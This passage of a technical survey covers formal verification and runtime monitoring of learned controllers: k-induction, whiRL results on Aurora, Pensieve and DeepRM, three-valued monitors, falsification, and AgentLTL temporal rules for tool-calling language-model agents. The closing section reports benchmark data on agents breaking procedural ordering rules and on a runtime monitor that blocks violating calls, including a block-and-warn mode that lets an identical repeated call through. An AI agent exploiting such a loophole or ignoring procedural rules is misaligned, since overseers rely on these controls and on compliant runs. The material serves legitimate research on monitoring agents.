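For the toy, there is no solution at k = 0, 1 or 2. The run starts in a bad network, and even if the network then turns good, the controller first raises the rate and then holds it once, in (good, up), a state to which it can't return without another reduction. At k = 3 the solver finds (bad, hold), (good, down), (good, up), (good, hold), with a step from the last state to itself, which is the same lasso as before. (Tools count differently. NuSMV writes out the repeated state at the end, so it would report this lasso at bound 4.)

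If we had stopped at k = 2, we would have found no counterexample, even though the requirement fails. Cavada and colleagues show the same effect with a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and starts again. The formula G(y = 4 → X y = 6) is false, since 5 follows 4. But with the bound limited to 4, NuSMV finds no violation and exits without a verdict, because a run of that length stops at the value 4 and contains no next value. A second false formula, ¬G F(y = 2), states that the counter takes the value 2 only finitely often. NuSMV refutes it at bound 8, when the counter first returns to 0 and closes a loop. When they restricted NuSMV to runs without loops, it found no violation at length 12 and would not have found one at any length.

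For a finite model, searching up to a large enough k determines whether the formula holds. The toy's product has twelve pairs, and the shortest violating lasso never needs to contain the same pair twice, so finding no violation up to k = 11 would prove the formula. In realistic models the required k is usually far too large to reach, and with real-valued inputs it may not exist.

### Proving a safety property by k-induction

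*k-induction* proves a property for runs of every length using only queries of bounded length. For a safety property that every state must satisfy P, it has two parts:

1. No run from an initial state violates P within its first k states.
2. No sequence of k + 1 consecutive states, starting from any state at all, has k states that satisfy P followed by one that does not.

If both parts hold, P never fails. The first part rules out a failure in the first k states of a run. If the first failure came later, it would come right after k states that satisfy P, which the second part rules out.

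The second part also covers states that the system never reaches, so the tool can fail to prove a true property. Cavada and colleagues' counter is stored in a variable that can hold any value from 0 to 15, but the counter never exceeds 7. The invariant y ≤ 12 is therefore true, but with k = 1, NuSMV fails to prove it and prints the step from 12 to 13. This isn't a counterexample, because the counter never reaches 12. The invariant y ≤ 6 is false, because the counter does go from 6 to 7. When NuSMV fails to prove this invariant, it prints that step in the same way, so the printed step alone doesn't show whether an invariant is false.

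One remedy is to prove a stronger invariant, such as y ≤ 7, which implies y ≤ 12. This proof succeeds at k = 1 because every value from 0 to 7 leads to another value in that range. The other remedy is to increase k. A value of 13 can only follow 12, which can only follow 11, and so on down to 8. No value leads to 8, since 7 leads to 0. So at most five permitted values can precede 13, and the proof succeeds when the query requires six.

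### Proving a liveness property by k-induction

A liveness proof asks whether the required event can stay away for k steps in a row. Call the event e. For the keep-raising requirement, e is bad ∨ up, because the requirement is equivalent to G F(bad ∨ up). Amir and colleagues have the solver look for states s₁, …, s_k, again starting anywhere, such that

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ ¬e(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬e(s_k).

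Here k counts the states. If there is no solution, e occurs at least once in any k consecutive steps, so it occurs infinitely often. In fact this proves more than the original requirement, because it sets a deadline:

G(e ∨ X e ∨ … ∨ X^{k−1} e).

A solution alone, however, doesn't refute the requirement. For a variant of the toy that always holds the rate exactly twice between increases, the query has a solution at k = 2, namely the two *hold* steps, even though the controller keeps raising the rate forever. At k = 3 there is no solution, which proves the requirement with a deadline of three steps. For the original toy, the query has a solution at every k because the controller can stay in (good, hold) indefinitely. This state is reachable and leads back to itself, so the steps without an increase form a loop, which refutes the requirement.

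In a system with infinitely many states, both methods can fail. Suppose a controller reads a number n with no upper limit at the start, then holds the rate for n steps between increases. Every run keeps raising the rate, so there is no violation to find. But for every k, some run goes k steps without an increase, so the induction never succeeds either.

### whiRL and the Aurora congestion controller

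In 2019, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented Verily, a tool for verifying learned network controllers. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) introduced whiRL, which performs bounded model checking, in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Amir and colleagues followed with whiRL 2.0, which alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k until one of them succeeds or time runs out. Both versions of whiRL were tried on Aurora, the video streamer Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM.

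Like the method of Akintunde and colleagues, whiRL links k copies of the network with constraints and passes the result to Marabou, a solver for neural networks. In the worst case, checking a network with n neurons takes time proportional to 2ⁿ, so checking k copies takes time proportional to 2^{kn}. The problem is manageable because the networks are small and consecutive inputs overlap. Aurora, for example, reads three statistics for each of its last ten decisions, so two consecutive inputs share the statistics for nine decisions.

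Aurora's network has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. The original used a curved activation function that Marabou can't handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network earned a similar reward, and all their results are for this version. A positive output r raises the rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

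The requirements use two input conditions. The network is *excellent* if, for all ten recent decisions, delays are within 1% of the minimum and almost constant, and every packet arrives. It is *lossy* if delays meet the same conditions but the computer sends packets at least twice as fast as they arrive, which happens on links that drop excess packets instead of queueing them.

| Requirement | Formula | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 |
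|---|---|---|---|
| In an excellent network, keep changing the rate | F G excellent → G F(r ≠ 0) | no violation up to k = 10 | not reported |
| In an excellent network, keep raising the rate | F G excellent → G F(r > 0) | violated at k = 2 | proved at k = 2 |
| In a lossy network, lower the rate at once | G(lossy → r < 0) | violated at k = 1 | not proved; see below |
| In a lossy network, keep lowering the rate | F G lossy → G F(r < 0) | no violation up to k = 8 | proved at k = 5 |

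The last row shows what k-induction adds. With whiRL 1.0, the queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. Those for k = 9 and 10 hit the 24-hour limit. These queries did not rule out a longer loop or a violation that never repeats a state. The k-induction query at k = 5 ruled out both in about four and a half hours. It also showed that in a network that stays lossy, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate.

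The results in the second row conflict. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate to the minimum, although the network is excellent throughout. Amir and colleagues write that whiRL 1.0 could not verify this requirement, but they report a proof that took a few seconds. Two consecutive states from such a loop would be a solution to the induction query at k = 2, so the two results can't both be true of the same network with the same thresholds. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora, which might explain the discrepancy, but they don't discuss the earlier counterexample. Neither verdict is safe to rely on without rerunning the query on the network that will be used.

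More training didn't remove the violations. Eliyahu and colleagues ran whiRL after each of Aurora's seven training episodes. The two requirements with known violations failed every time, while the others already passed after the first episode. The researchers suspect that the reward penalises some kinds of bad behaviour heavily, so the network quickly learns to avoid those but not others.

### The invariants found for Aurora

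Unlike the toy, Aurora violates the no-reduction requirement, G(excellent → r ≥ 0). Amir and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker statement that is true, of the form

G(excellent → r > b),

where b is a negative number, so that Aurora never lowers the rate by |b| or more in an excellent network. whiRL 2.0 finds b by repeatedly halving an interval. It starts with a very negative number that the output can't reach and with 0, which it can. Then it asks Marabou whether the output can be at or below the midpoint. If so, the midpoint replaces the upper end of the interval, and otherwise the lower end. The search stops when the interval is as narrow as the user wants, which takes a few seconds.

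The other invariant concerns lossy networks. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive. A similar search finds a lower limit L such that Aurora always lowers its sending rate if all ten recent ratios lie between L and P. This replaces the failed requirement in the third row with one that holds for a narrower range of inputs.

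Both results concern a single decision. They hold at every step of every run because whiRL treats every possible input as a starting state, so later steps need no separate proof.

Amir and colleagues then repeated the lossy-network search on several copies of Aurora that had been trained on the same data and earned similar rewards. In some copies, the failure to lower the rate occurred only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, it depended on the absolute size of the ratios. Policies that earn similar rewards in training can therefore respond differently to conditions outside it.

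### Pensieve and DeepRM

Pensieve chooses the resolution for each four-second chunk of a video, based on download times and on how much video the viewer has in reserve. Its network has 384 neurons. One of its inputs is the number of chunks left, which falls at every step, so no state can repeat and a search for loops is pointless. Eliyahu and colleagues used requirements with a deadline instead. If *fast* means that chunks download more quickly than they play and *low* means that Pensieve chooses the lowest resolution, one of them, applied from the start of a video, is

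(fast ∧ X fast ∧ … ∧ X^{k−1} fast) → (¬low ∨ X ¬low ∨ … ∨ X^{k−1} ¬low).

whiRL found a violation for every k from 2 to 8. In the longest, Pensieve streams a 36-second video on an excellent connection and picks the lowest resolution for every chunk after the first. The opposite requirement is that on a slow connection Pensieve must choose the lowest resolution at least once in k steps. It had no violation for the same values of k, and the check took about an hour for k = 8. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that the reward penalises interruptions much more than poor picture quality.

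Amir and colleagues proved a related requirement, G(slow → ¬high), with k = 1 in about 20 minutes, where *high* means the highest resolution. The proof assumes that the viewer has exactly four seconds of video in reserve and that the last eight chunks all took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. It doesn't cover connections whose speed varies from chunk to chunk.

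DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. Its network has only 20 neurons, and at each step it either starts one of up to five queued jobs or waits. A small job needs a tenth of the processors and memory for one step, and a large job needs all of both for 20 steps. whiRL 1.0 gave these results, each within seconds:

| Situation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the resources in use, five small jobs waiting | G(half ∧ five small → ¬wait) | proved |
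| All resources free, one large job waiting | G(free ∧ one large → ¬wait) | violated at k = 1 |
| No resources free, five small jobs waiting | G(full ∧ five small → wait) | violated at k = 1 |
| No resources free, five large jobs waiting | G(full ∧ five large → wait) | violated at k = 1 |

(One sentence in the paper describes the proved requirement as the one about a single large job, but the list of results counts that one as violated.)

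whiRL 2.0 explained the pattern. Amir and colleagues let the inputs for resource use take any value, which gives an over-approximation, and asked how the network scores its options when the queue holds five identical jobs. They proved that it always scores "start job 2" above "wait". So DeepRM never waits in this situation, even when nothing is free. The last two requirements fail in every state to which they apply, and the counterexamples that whiRL 1.0 found were typical.

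The proved requirement holds for the same poor reason, so an engineer who saw only the verdict might wrongly conclude that DeepRM takes the free resources into account. The replacement test for vacuity would have exposed the problem, because the formula still holds when *true* replaces the condition that half the resources are in use.

### Larger networks and longer runs

Later work has verified larger networks, but often for requirements about a single decision. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, proved requirements for policies on six standard control tasks. The largest network, which controls a pendulum, has layers of 300 and 400 neurons, and its only requirement is that the policy applies no large torque near the upright position. Two other networks, each with two layers of 256 neurons, also had requirements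 about a single decision.

Their requirements over many steps involved these networks:

| Task | Requirement | Network |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2, two nonlinear systems | always reach the target eventually | two layers of 20 neurons |
| Tora, a cart with a rotating arm | always stay in the safe region | three layers of 100 or 200 neurons |

The liveness results concern networks slightly smaller than Aurora's, while the safety result extends to networks with 600 neurons. The verifier by Yang and colleagues checks runs up to a chosen maximum length. It needs a known environment and can't handle randomness, and they name its long running time as a weakness.

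Work from 2025 and 2026 avoids part of this limit by not encoding the network as constraints. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb checked language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but on a frozen-lake task with only 17 states. The 2026 work on taxiing aircraft covered 320 steps, but used learned models of the loop. Size can mean the number of neurons, states or steps, and a method that handles a large number of one may not handle a large number of the others.

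Another way to cover many steps is to calculate, after each one, a region that contains every state the system could have reached. Marzari and colleagues note that this region becomes less precise as the run gets longer, because each step adds some states that the system can't reach. Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces reduces the error but requires more computation.

A *certificate* proves a property for runs of any length. For a safety property, it is a function that separates the safe starting states from the unsafe states with a boundary that no step crosses. The proof that y ≤ 7 for the counter used the same idea, with a single step of induction covering every run. For a requirement that the system settle at a target, a *Lyapunov function* gives each state a number that falls with every step until the system reaches the target. Researchers often train a second neural network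 to supply such a function, and the survey cites work from 2024 and 2025 that verifies the result. The verifier then has to handle both the certificate and the policy, so the number of neurons still limits what it can prove.

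## Checking recorded and running executions

Many learned systems are too large to model, or work in environments that nobody can describe as a transition system. Engineers can still use *runtime verification*, which means running the system, recording which propositions hold at each step and checking a formula against the record. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) describes this as much easier than model checking, because it covers only the observed executions. Engineers can check a finished log or check the system while it runs.

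A log also contains less information than a model. When a model checker reaches the same state twice, it has found a loop that the system can repeat forever. Two identical log entries don't prove there is a loop, because a log usually records only a few variables. Two good/hold entries in a row may come from the toy controller, which is then stuck, or from the variant that holds exactly twice between increases and never gets stuck.

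### When a trace ends

LTL's standard definitions assume an infinite trace, so they have to change for a log. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study *finite-trace LTL* (LTLf), which has the same syntax. If *last* is the number of the final step, the two basic operators become:

- τ, i ⊨ X φ if i < last and τ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- τ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j with i ≤ j ≤ last and τ, j ⊨ ψ, and τ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

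F up is therefore false on a log that contains no *up*, even if the controller would have raised the rate one step later. G good is true if the network was good throughout the log.

At the final step, X up and X ¬up are both false, because there is no next step. On an infinite trace, exactly one of them would be true. This causes trouble for the toy's next-step response, G(down → X(good → up)). Any log that ends with *down* violates it, although the controller has done nothing wrong. The formula needs an exception for the end:

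G(down → Last ∨ X(good → up)).

Here *Last* stands for ¬X *true*, which holds only at the final step.

On a finite log, recurrence and stability lose their usual meaning. G F p requires that at every step, including the final one, p holds then or later, which is equivalent to p holding at the final step. F G p is equivalent to the same condition. The keep-raising requirement, F G good → G F up, therefore becomes "if the network is good at the final step, the controller raises the rate at that step", and the verdict depends only on when the recording stops. The toy's log bad/down, good/up satisfies the requirement. If the recording continues for one more step, good/hold, the log violates it, and if the network then turns bad, the log satisfies it again.

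In LTLf, the response formula G(p → F q) still has a sensible meaning, which is that whenever p holds, q holds at that step or a later one before the execution ends. LTLf suits executions that end, such as the plans and business processes researchers already used it for. For example, "eventually an invoice" is false if an order process finishes and the customer never received an invoice.

De Giacomo and Vardi also extend LTLf with regular expressions, which describe patterns of steps. Their logic, LDLf, can express the earlier requirement that a status report p goes out at every even step. The formula is [(true; true)*] p, which means p holds after any even number of steps. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for both logics, so the extra expressive power doesn't change the worst-case complexity.

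### Monitors with three verdicts

If a log is only the beginning of a longer run, LTLf can give the wrong answer, because it treats an event that hasn't happened yet as one that never will. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A formula φ is

- *satisfied* after a finite prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies φ,
- *violated* if no infinite continuation satisfies φ,
- *undecided* otherwise.

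Their example concerns C++ programs, which initialise their static objects before the main function starts, but in no fixed order. If a thread starts too early, the objects it needs to coordinate with other threads may not exist yet. The requirement is ¬spawn U init, where *spawn* means that a thread starts and *init* means that initialisation is complete. The monitor's verdict is inconclusive until one of these events occurs. If *init* comes first, the requirement is satisfied whatever happens later, and if *spawn* comes first, it is violated.

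Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that a final verdict never changes as the execution continues. Every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one, so the earlier verdict already covers it.

The next table shows three formulas on a run of the changed toy controller, which lowers the rate in a good network after an *up*.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
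| Network and action | bad/down | good/up | good/down | good/up |
| G(good → ¬down) | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |
| F up | undecided | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| G(down → F up) | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The no-reduction requirement has the form G(p → q). A single step where p holds and q doesn't refutes it, as happens here at step 2. No finite run can confirm it, since the next step could always be the first violation. A single *up* confirms F up, but a finite run without one can't refute it because an *up* may still come.

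The last formula has the form G(p → F q). Its monitor never reaches a final verdict because, after any prefix, the controller could still satisfy the formula by choosing *up* at every later step or violate it by choosing *down* at every later step.

Some monitors split "undecided" into "currently true" and "currently false", depending on whether the prefix satisfies the formula under a finite-trace semantics, as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) explains. Under LTLf, G(down → F up) would be currently false at steps 0 and 2, when the controller has lowered the rate but not yet raised it again, and currently true at steps 1 and 3. An operator can use these verdicts to see which obligations are open, but a verdict that alternates doesn't show whether the requirement will hold in the long run.

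### Which formulas a monitor can decide

Bauer and colleagues build a monitor by translating both φ and ¬φ into Büchi automata. In each automaton, they mark the states from which some infinite trace can still be accepted. Finding these states takes the same kind of search for cycles as model checking. As the system runs, the monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in. Once none of the possible states in the automaton for φ is marked, no continuation can satisfy φ, and the verdict is "violated". Once none is marked in the automaton for ¬φ, the verdict is "satisfied".

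The automaton for the negation of the keep-raising requirement can stay in its *waiting* state on any input. This state is marked because the steps that follow could still have a good network and no *up*. The monitor can therefore never report "satisfied". It can never report "violated" either, because a later *up* or bad step is always possible.

Bauer and colleagues tested how often this happens on the formulas behind Dwyer's specification patterns. Of 97 usable LTL formulas, 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "undecided". Many requirements written for model checking may therefore provide no information when monitored unchanged. The other 54 formulas produced monitors with roughly as many states as the formula had symbols, far below the worst case, which is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

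A formula is *monitorable* if, after every finite prefix, some continuation leads to a final verdict. All safety properties are monitorable. So are all *co-safety* properties: if a co-safety property holds, some finite prefix of the execution confirms it. The formula X p ∨ G F p is not monitorable, although some executions reach a verdict. If p holds at the second step, the formula is satisfied. Otherwise only G F p remains, which no finite prefix can confirm or refute.

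A monitor can stay undecided forever even when the formula is monitorable. An example is F up ∨ G bad, which requires the controller to raise the rate at some point unless the network is always bad. An *up* after any prefix would satisfy it, so it is monitorable. An endless run of bad/down satisfies the formula and an endless run of good/hold violates it, but the monitor stays undecided at every step of both. The lack of an alarm is therefore not evidence that this formula holds, whereas for a safety property it is at least weak evidence, because every violation eventually triggers an alarm.

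These limits apply when the monitor has no information about the system. If it has a reliable model, it only needs to check continuations that the model allows. A monitor with the toy's original rules could confirm the no-reduction requirement before the first step. It still couldn't reach a verdict on keep-raising, because the rules don't determine whether the network will stay good.

The event that matters may also be hidden from the monitor. In the pedestrian example, the software records the detector's report *det* but not the fact *ped*, so a log can't directly show that the car failed to brake for a pedestrian whom the detector missed. Bollig treats such cases as *diagnosis*, where the monitor should eventually be able to detect a hidden error from the events it can observe. This works if every run with an error later produces a signal that error-free runs never produce. But there may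 be no limit on how long the signal takes to appear, and then the monitor isn't guaranteed to report the error within any fixed number of steps.

### Adding a deadline

Engineers usually handle a formula that a monitor can't decide by adding a deadline. They replace G(p → F q) with "response within k steps". The monitor then counts the steps since the oldest p that has had no q, and reports a violation if the deadline passes. It still can't confirm that the requirement holds, because a later p might not get a q within k steps.

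However, the new formula is stricter than the original. A controller that holds the rate five times between increases keeps raising the rate forever, but it violates "never go five good steps in a row without raising the rate". When the alarm goes off, an engineer has to decide whether the controller is faulty or the deadline is too short. A longer deadline causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to expose a real fault.

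*Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Caldas, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) checks recordings of four driving scenarios, in which another vehicle changes lanes, against two requirements. The first sets a deadline in clock time, requiring the car to brake within 0.5 seconds whenever the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds. The second requires the car to brake immediately whenever it is less than 7 metres from the vehicle ahead. All four recordings satisfied the deadline requirement but violated the immediate one, because the distance fell below 7 metres between the first and second seconds and the car didn't brake.

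Suppose a recording stops 0.2 seconds after the time to collision falls below the threshold, and the car hasn't braked yet. Finite-trace rules count this as a violation, while a three-valued monitor would leave the requirement undecided. Someone who counts violations over thousands of short simulations should know which rule the tool applies.

### Searching for a violation

Checking logs finds a fault only if a recorded run exposed it. *Falsification* deliberately looks for such a run. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe it as a search for an input that makes the system violate its specification, and note that finding none does not guarantee that the system meets it. A falsification program simulates a scenario, calculates how close the run came to a violation, changes the scenario to bring the next run closer,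 and repeats. For requirements on numerical signals, STL's robustness value measures this closeness.

The toy needs a different measure, because its propositions are only true or false. Take the requirement never to go five good steps in a row without raising the rate. A suitable score is five minus the longest sequence of good steps without an *up*, so a score of 0 is a violation. The scenario is the network's condition at each of seven steps, the first of which is always bad. A search might go as follows, changing one step each time:

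| Network (B = bad, G = good) | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B G B G G B G | down, up, down, up, hold, down, up | 4 |
| B G B G G G G | down, up, down, up, hold, hold, hold | 2 |
| B G G G G G G | down, up, hold, hold, hold, hold, hold | 0 |

The third run is the seven-step violation from the first section. The search found it without using the controller's rules, so the same method would work if a large neural network chose the actions.

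The benefit grows with the length of the violation. Suppose the limit is twenty good steps instead of five. The toy then violates the requirement within 22 steps only if the network is good at all 21 steps after the first. If good and bad are equally likely at each step, random simulation needs about 2.1 million runs on average to find the violation. A search that tries changing each of the 21 steps, keeps the first change that lowers the score and repeats needs at most about 420 runs, because it can always make the longest good stretch longer. The exception is a search that starts from a network that is always bad. No single change then lowers the score, because the controller responds to one good step by raising the rate, so the search has to accept changes that leave the score the same or start again from another scenario.

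To falsify a specification with VerifAI, a toolkit for systems with learned components, the user describes a space of scenarios. A sampler chooses scenarios from that space, an external simulator runs each one, and a monitor scores the result.

A violation found by falsification is a real execution of the simulator, while a counterexample from an over-approximation may not be. The physical system may still behave differently if the simulator is inaccurate. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. The search targets scenarios likely to violate the specification, so the share that pass does not show how often the system passes in use, which has to be estimated from random samples.

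### What a number of clean runs supports

Suppose a system violates a requirement in a fraction p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we observe n clean runs, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. To get the bound down to one in a million, we would need about three million clean runs. One reason why Marzari and colleagues call for formal verification is that tests alone can't rule out failures under rare conditions.

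The bound applies only to the distribution of scenarios the runs came from. Suppose a team tests the toy on seven-step runs, using the five-step deadline, in a simulator where each step after the first is good with probability 0.2. The violation rate is 0.2⁶, or 0.0064%, so there is about a 98% chance that 300 runs are all clean. The team correctly concludes that the rate in its simulator is at most 1%. In the earlier network, where each step is good with probability 0.9, the violation rate is 53%, which the team could not have calculated from the 300 runs.

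The runs also have to be independent, and the policy has to stay the same. If a team finds a violation, retrains the policy and tests it on the same 300 scenarios, the new policy may pass only because it has learned those scenarios. A bound for seven-step runs doesn't apply to a day of operation. No finite run can violate a liveness property without a deadline, so the count of violations would be zero even for a controller that never raises the rate.

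### Learning a policy from samples

The same arithmetic limits what reinforcement learning can guarantee. An LTL formula can be the training objective, in which case the learner looks for a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies the formulas for which a learner can guarantee a good result from finitely many samples.

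Under the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard, the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so in every environment with finitely many states and actions, without knowing the transition probabilities. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

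By the theorem, this is possible if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. The formula a ∧ X a is finitary, with H = 2, but F a and G a are not.

Two small environments show why. Both start in a state g with two actions. In the first, action 1 moves the learner to state h with probability p, and action 2 moves it to state q with probability p. Otherwise, the learner stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. The learner can't leave h or q, and the objective is F h. In each environment, the best policy always takes the action that can lead to h, and succeeds with probability 1.

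Until the learner has seen a transition out of g, it can't tell the environments apart and can only guess. The probability that N samples contain no such transition is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. This is true even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

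The proof extends this example to every formula that isn't finitary. Each of these has a lasso whose verdict can still change after any number of repeats of the loop, if the right steps follow. For G ¬q, the loop is a state without q, and a visit to q changes the verdict. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two environments with the propositions from such a lasso and its alternative ending, so that learning the formula becomes the problem of learning F h. In their experiments on the original example, existing learning algorithms needed many more samples as p decreased from 0.1 to 0.001.

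The theorem also rules out guarantees for safety properties, even though a monitor can detect their violations. Adding a deadline isn't enough to avoid this. "Never go five good steps in a row without raising the rate" is a safety property with a deadline, but it isn't finitary because the first violation can come at any time. Restricting the requirement to the first 1,000 steps would make it finitary.

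The theorem concerns learning a near-optimal policy in an unknown environment, not testing a fixed policy, so the 3/n bound still holds for runs of a fixed length. A policy trained on F h may still be good, but no finite number of samples can guarantee in every environment that it is near-optimal. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that provides this guarantee when the user can state the smallest transition probability in the environment, which in the example means knowing how small p can be.

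Several other algorithms replace the formula with an easier objective. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), these algorithms typically translate the formula into an automaton that gives out rewards, and add numerical settings such as a discount on later rewards. As these settings approach a limit, the best policy for the rewards becomes the best policy for the formula. Training always uses settings short of that limit, so the learned policy may be optimal for the rewards but not for the formula. The translation can also be wrong. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the first method of this kind, which Sadigh and colleagues had proposed in 2014.

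## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a search engine, a file reader or a payment service. The program around the model runs each call, returns the result to the model and usually logs both. This log is a finite trace, so we can check temporal rules on it as in the previous section, regardless of the model's size.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for such rules. They record each step of a run as a tuple

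c = (tool name, arguments, result, position).

A typical rule is the eventual-response formula G(search → F cite), which means that whenever the agent searches, it must cite something at that step or later. The run *search, read, cite* satisfies this rule, but *search, cite, search* violates it if the run ends there, because no citation follows the last search.

This reading assumes that *search* is true only at the steps where the agent searches. AgentLTL's built-in propositions instead refer to the whole trace, so Called(search) is true at every step if the agent searches anywhere in the run. The formula then requires only that an agent that searches also cites something at some point in the run, so an agent that cites first and searches afterwards passes. To express the intended rule, a user has to define a proposition about the current step, which AgentLTL allows.

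The built-in ordering rule can also give unintended results. Before(authenticate, read) compares the first call to each tool and is false if either call never happens. An agent that never reads customer data therefore violates it, the same problem the until operator caused in the earlier precedence formula. An agent that authenticates, logs out and then reads the data satisfies it, because the rule checks only the order of the first calls.

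AgentLTL can also express "the agent closes every file it opens", which plain LTL can't when the files aren't known in advance. It collects the names of the opened files from the log and writes the rule as a separate, ordinary LTL formula for each file.

### The compliance score

A procedure in AgentLTL is a list of rules κᵢ, each with a positive weight wᵢ. The *compliance score* of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

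In one of Elkoussy and Perez's example runs, the agent has to fetch a list of numbers, send each to a processing tool (one tool for even numbers, another for odd ones) and add up the results with a sum tool. The list is 8, 2 and 46, each number becomes 11, and the answer is 33. The run has six rules:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Call the list tool | 2 |
| Call the sum tool | 2 |
| Process a number before calling the sum tool | 4 |
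| Call the list tool before the sum tool | 3 |
| Make at least three processing calls | 3 |
| Call the even-number tool at least three times | 3 |

The weights add up to 17. If the agent calls the sum tool before it has processed any number but does everything else correctly, it loses 4 points and scores 13/17, or about 0.76. If it processes all three numbers but adds the results itself, its answer of 33 is correct. However, because the rules overlap, this single omission breaks the second, third and fourth rules, which have a total weight of 9, so the agent scores only 8/17, or about 0.47.

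The score therefore depends heavily on which rules the author writes and how they are weighted. Elkoussy and Perez set the weights by hand. They sort the rules into six layers so that a single wrong number early in a run doesn't ruin the whole score. The table shows each layer and the share of its checks that two of the tested models passed.

| Layer | What the rules require | Weight per rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B |
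|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | the right branch, and not the forbidden one | 2 | 0.946 | 0.862 |
| L2 | the arguments given in the task | 1.5 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| L3 | the whole sequence of calls in order | 4 | 0.153 | 0.686 |
| L4 | particular pairs of calls in order | 3 | 0.312 | 0.805 |
| L5 | the right number of calls to each tool | 3 | 0.950 | 0.889 |
| L6 | exact arguments, including computed ones | 1 | 0.961 | 0.944 |
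| | **Compliance score** | | 0.735 | 0.874 |
| | **Correct answers** | | 0.944 | 0.433 |

These layers use only AgentLTL's propositions about order, counts and arguments. No layer needs the temporal operators G or F, so the benchmark tests only a small part of the language.

### How well models follow a procedure

The benchmark has twelve task templates, which combine loops, branches and lists. In one, the agent must call a tool with 1, 2, 3 and so on, add each even result and twice each odd result to a total, and stop when the total reaches a target. Each template has five difficulty levels, and the reference runs take between 2 and 50 calls. Each of the seven models made six runs per template and level, or 360 runs, in each setting. The tools do fixed arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so a model can't predict their results.

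Keeping the whole sequence in order was the weakest layer for every model. Even the best one, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed only 68.6% of these checks.

The two models in the table above show why answers and compliance need separate scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed 15.3% of the sequence checks, so most of its ordering violations can't have changed the answer. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often make several calls at once when the procedure requires one at a time. This may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but it would matter for an agent that must check a patient's other medicines before recommending a drug.

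Qwen3-Next-80B, by contrast, followed most of the rules but got more than half of the answers wrong. In some templates the agent has to keep a running total itself, and rules about tool calls don't check that arithmetic.

All of these results come from a synthetic environment where tools never fail and always return the same result for the same input. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether the scores would be similar with real tools.

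### Warning an agent during a run

AgentLTL can also use the same rules to intervene while an agent works. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the log so far and checks whether the resulting log violates a rule no matter what calls follow. As with the monitors in the previous section, this is possible only for rules with a finite bad prefix, such as the toy controller's five-step deadline.

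Elkoussy and Perez compared runs without intervention to two settings:

- *Block-and-warn* refuses a call that would break a rule and sends the agent a warning. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
- *Soft-block* also refuses the call, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no intervention | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct, no intervention | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
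|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.767 | 0.597 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.508 | 0.911 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.944 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
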